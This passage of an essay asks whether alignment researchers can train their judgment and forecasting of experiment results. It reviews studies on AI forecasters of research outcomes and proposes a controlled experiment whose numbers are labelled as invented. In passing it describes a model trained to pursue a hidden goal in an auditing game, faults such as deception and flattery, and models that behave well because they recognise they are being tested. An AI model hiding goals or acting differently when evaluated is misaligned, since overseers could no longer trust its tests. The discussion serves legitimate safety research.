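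The exercise exposes people talking themselves into an assumption because their plan needs it, a mistake that could easily occur in research too. But the puzzle has a solution, and the game shows at once whether a plan has worked. Raemon acknowledges the gap, and thinks that when people say what good taste in this kind of research is, "we are guessing". He has also proposed an experiment in which people would practise several very different kinds of problem in random order, while a control group skips the programme. It would test whether people who meet a kind of problem late in the programme do better on it than people who meet it early. That would be a useful measure of transfer between puzzles, but it would leave transfer from puzzles to alignment research untested.

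Nanda advises new researchers on research taste, the judgment behind decisions such as which problem to choose or which odd result to pursue. He thinks people learn it mostly from experience, and slowly, because they may not find out for months or years whether a project was a good idea. They can learn faster by writing down a prediction before each experiment, guessing a paper's results before reading them, and reviewing their mistakes. He also recommends guessing a mentor's advice before asking for it and, if the guess was wrong, working out why.

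The advice about mentors gives trainees quick feedback, but its quality depends on the mentors. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced safety researchers rated AI-written research proposals. Before any discussion, they agreed on which of two proposals was better an estimated 53 percent of the time, where chance would give 50. After they discussed the proposals in pairs, agreement reached 68 percent for the ratings they felt sure of. It reached 77 percent only on a set limited to pairs of proposals with a large difference in score. A trainee who learns to predict one mentor may therefore fail to predict the next. Even a trainee who could predict them all would have learned only what researchers currently believe, which is also the weakness of scoring forecasters on one another's answers.

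In a blind auditing game, the auditors' answers can be checked against a known fact. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams, who knew nothing about the goal, to find it. Three teams succeeded. The task is close to what an auditor of a dangerous model would have to do. One large difference is that some teams had access to the training data, where a search for suspicious documents could reveal the answer. The game tested the teams and their methods once, and nobody compared people who had played such games with people who had not, using a model that was new to both groups.

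Researchers can also predict the results of experiments before they are published. A survey conducted before the first paper on emergent misalignment came out in 2025 found that experts had not expected its results. Afterwards, one commenter wrote that this was just the kind of finding they would have predicted five years earlier. That may be true, but without predictions written down in advance, no one can distinguish foresight from hindsight. A single survey measures how well people predict, but it can't show whether practice would help.

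### Transfer measured in AI forecasters

The closest thing to a measurement of transfer comes from training AI systems to predict which of two competing research ideas performed better. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of such ideas from published papers. They trained a language model on 6,000 older pairs and tested it on 1,585 pairs that each included at least one newer idea. Accuracy rose from 51.9 to 77 percent.

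They also gave 45 of the test pairs to 25 human experts, five for each of five topics, including alignment. The experts' majority vote was right on 48.9 percent of the pairs, and the AI system was right on 64.4 percent. This seven-pair difference could be chance, but there is no sign that the experts' experience had taught them to predict results of this kind.

Part of the model's gain from training may have nothing to do with research. Wen and colleagues asked the model about each pair twice, with the ideas in a different order, and counted it wrong if it changed its answer. A model that only learned to ignore the order would have scored higher. Under this rule, guessing at random each time would score 25 percent, so the untrained model was doing better than the comparison with chance suggests.

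Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, came closer to testing the question of later systems. Their forecasters predicted whether training a given model on a given dataset would noticeably increase a fault such as deception or flattery. The researchers fitted their best forecaster to results from 12 weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones, using data it had not seen.

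Given one case in which the fault appeared and one in which it didn't, the forecaster rated the fault as more likely in the right case 80 percent of the time. Leading AI models with no special training did so 48 to 65 percent of the time. The forecaster's Brier score was 0.134 (lower is better). About 22 percent of the faults appeared, so a forecaster who knew that rate in advance and predicted it every time would have scored 0.172.

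The forecaster did about as well on the stronger models as it did when Chen and colleagues chose the test models at random, so the increase in capability made little difference, at least over this range. But the researchers trained all the stronger models in a similar way, and those models included GPT-4.1, which is far behind the systems of late 2026. They also measured the faults with multiple-choice questions. When they used the forecasts to remove harmful training examples, models gave better answers to those questions, but the benefit in longer conversations was unclear.

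These results show that past experiments contain some information about later ones, so there would be something to teach people in a training programme. They are not evidence about people, because an AI can study 6,000 past comparisons in a way no researcher can, and the alignment forecaster's strongest signal was a rating of how broadly the data encouraged bad behaviour, which a simple formula then combined with three others.

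### A proposed test on the next generation of models

Nobody has run the following experiment, and all its numbers are invented. It applies the control-group design from flight training to alignment researchers, treating the next generation of AI models as the equivalent of the aircraft.

The organisers recruit 72 alignment researchers and assign them at random to two groups. The practice group spends 20 hours working through 200 past experiments. Each case describes a method and how well it worked on one generation of models. The researcher predicts what happened on the next generation, gives a reason, and then sees the answer. The control group spends 20 hours reading about the same experiments with the results included. Any difference between the groups should come from predicting, not from knowing more papers. Cases that a researcher already knows don't count.

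Before developers release the next models, both groups predict how 40 current methods will perform on them. The organisers fix the wording, the tests and the scoring in advance, and record whether participants use AI forecasters.

The Brier score, the obvious choice here, is misleading because it also depends on how well a group knows the average success rate. Suppose 70 percent of the methods in the past cases had kept working. The practice group might learn this and give every method a 70 percent chance, while the control group, with no clear sense of the average, gives every method 50 percent. Their Brier scores differ even though neither group can tell a good method from a bad one.

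| Methods that work on the new models | Practice group's Brier score | Control group's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 28 of 40 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 20 of 40 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 12 of 40 | 0.37 | 0.25 |

Practice on the old models will look helpful if the new models resemble them, and harmful if most of the methods fail on the new models, as Anthropic's evaluations failed when models recognized they were being tested. Either result would depend on how much a single generation of models differed from earlier ones.

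The organisers should therefore also ask which of two methods will lose less of its effect on the new models, because participants can't answer that from the overall rate of survival. Suppose the control group chooses correctly 52 percent of the time and the practice group 58 percent, and individual scores in each group have a standard deviation of 9 points. With 36 people per group, the experiment would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That calculation treats the 40 methods as fixed, and another 40 might favour the other group, so the organisers would need to repeat the test with models from several developers and over more than one generation.

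The past cases should include some in which a trusted method or measure suddenly failed, and the organisers should leave one kind of failure out of the practice. In the 2018 pilot experiment, varied practice helped pilots with an emergency they had never rehearsed. It might also help researchers notice an unfamiliar way for a method to fail. The pilot result supports this only by analogy, but the organisers could test it using the kind of failure they left out.

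Even a clear success would leave the largest gap open, because skill at predicting the next generation might not extend to systems that differ from it as much as Ruthenis expects. The scores would also be only as reliable as the tests. If the new models recognise the tests and behave well because they are being tested, the organisers will mark wrong predictions as correct, and the practice group may learn to make more of them.

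Like tournament forecasters, the participants would also be answering other people's questions. The organisers could ask both groups to propose their own experiments and see, some years later, which ones had mattered. Somebody would have to judge that, and when Baig and colleagues asked experienced researchers to choose between proposals, the researchers' first opinions agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance.
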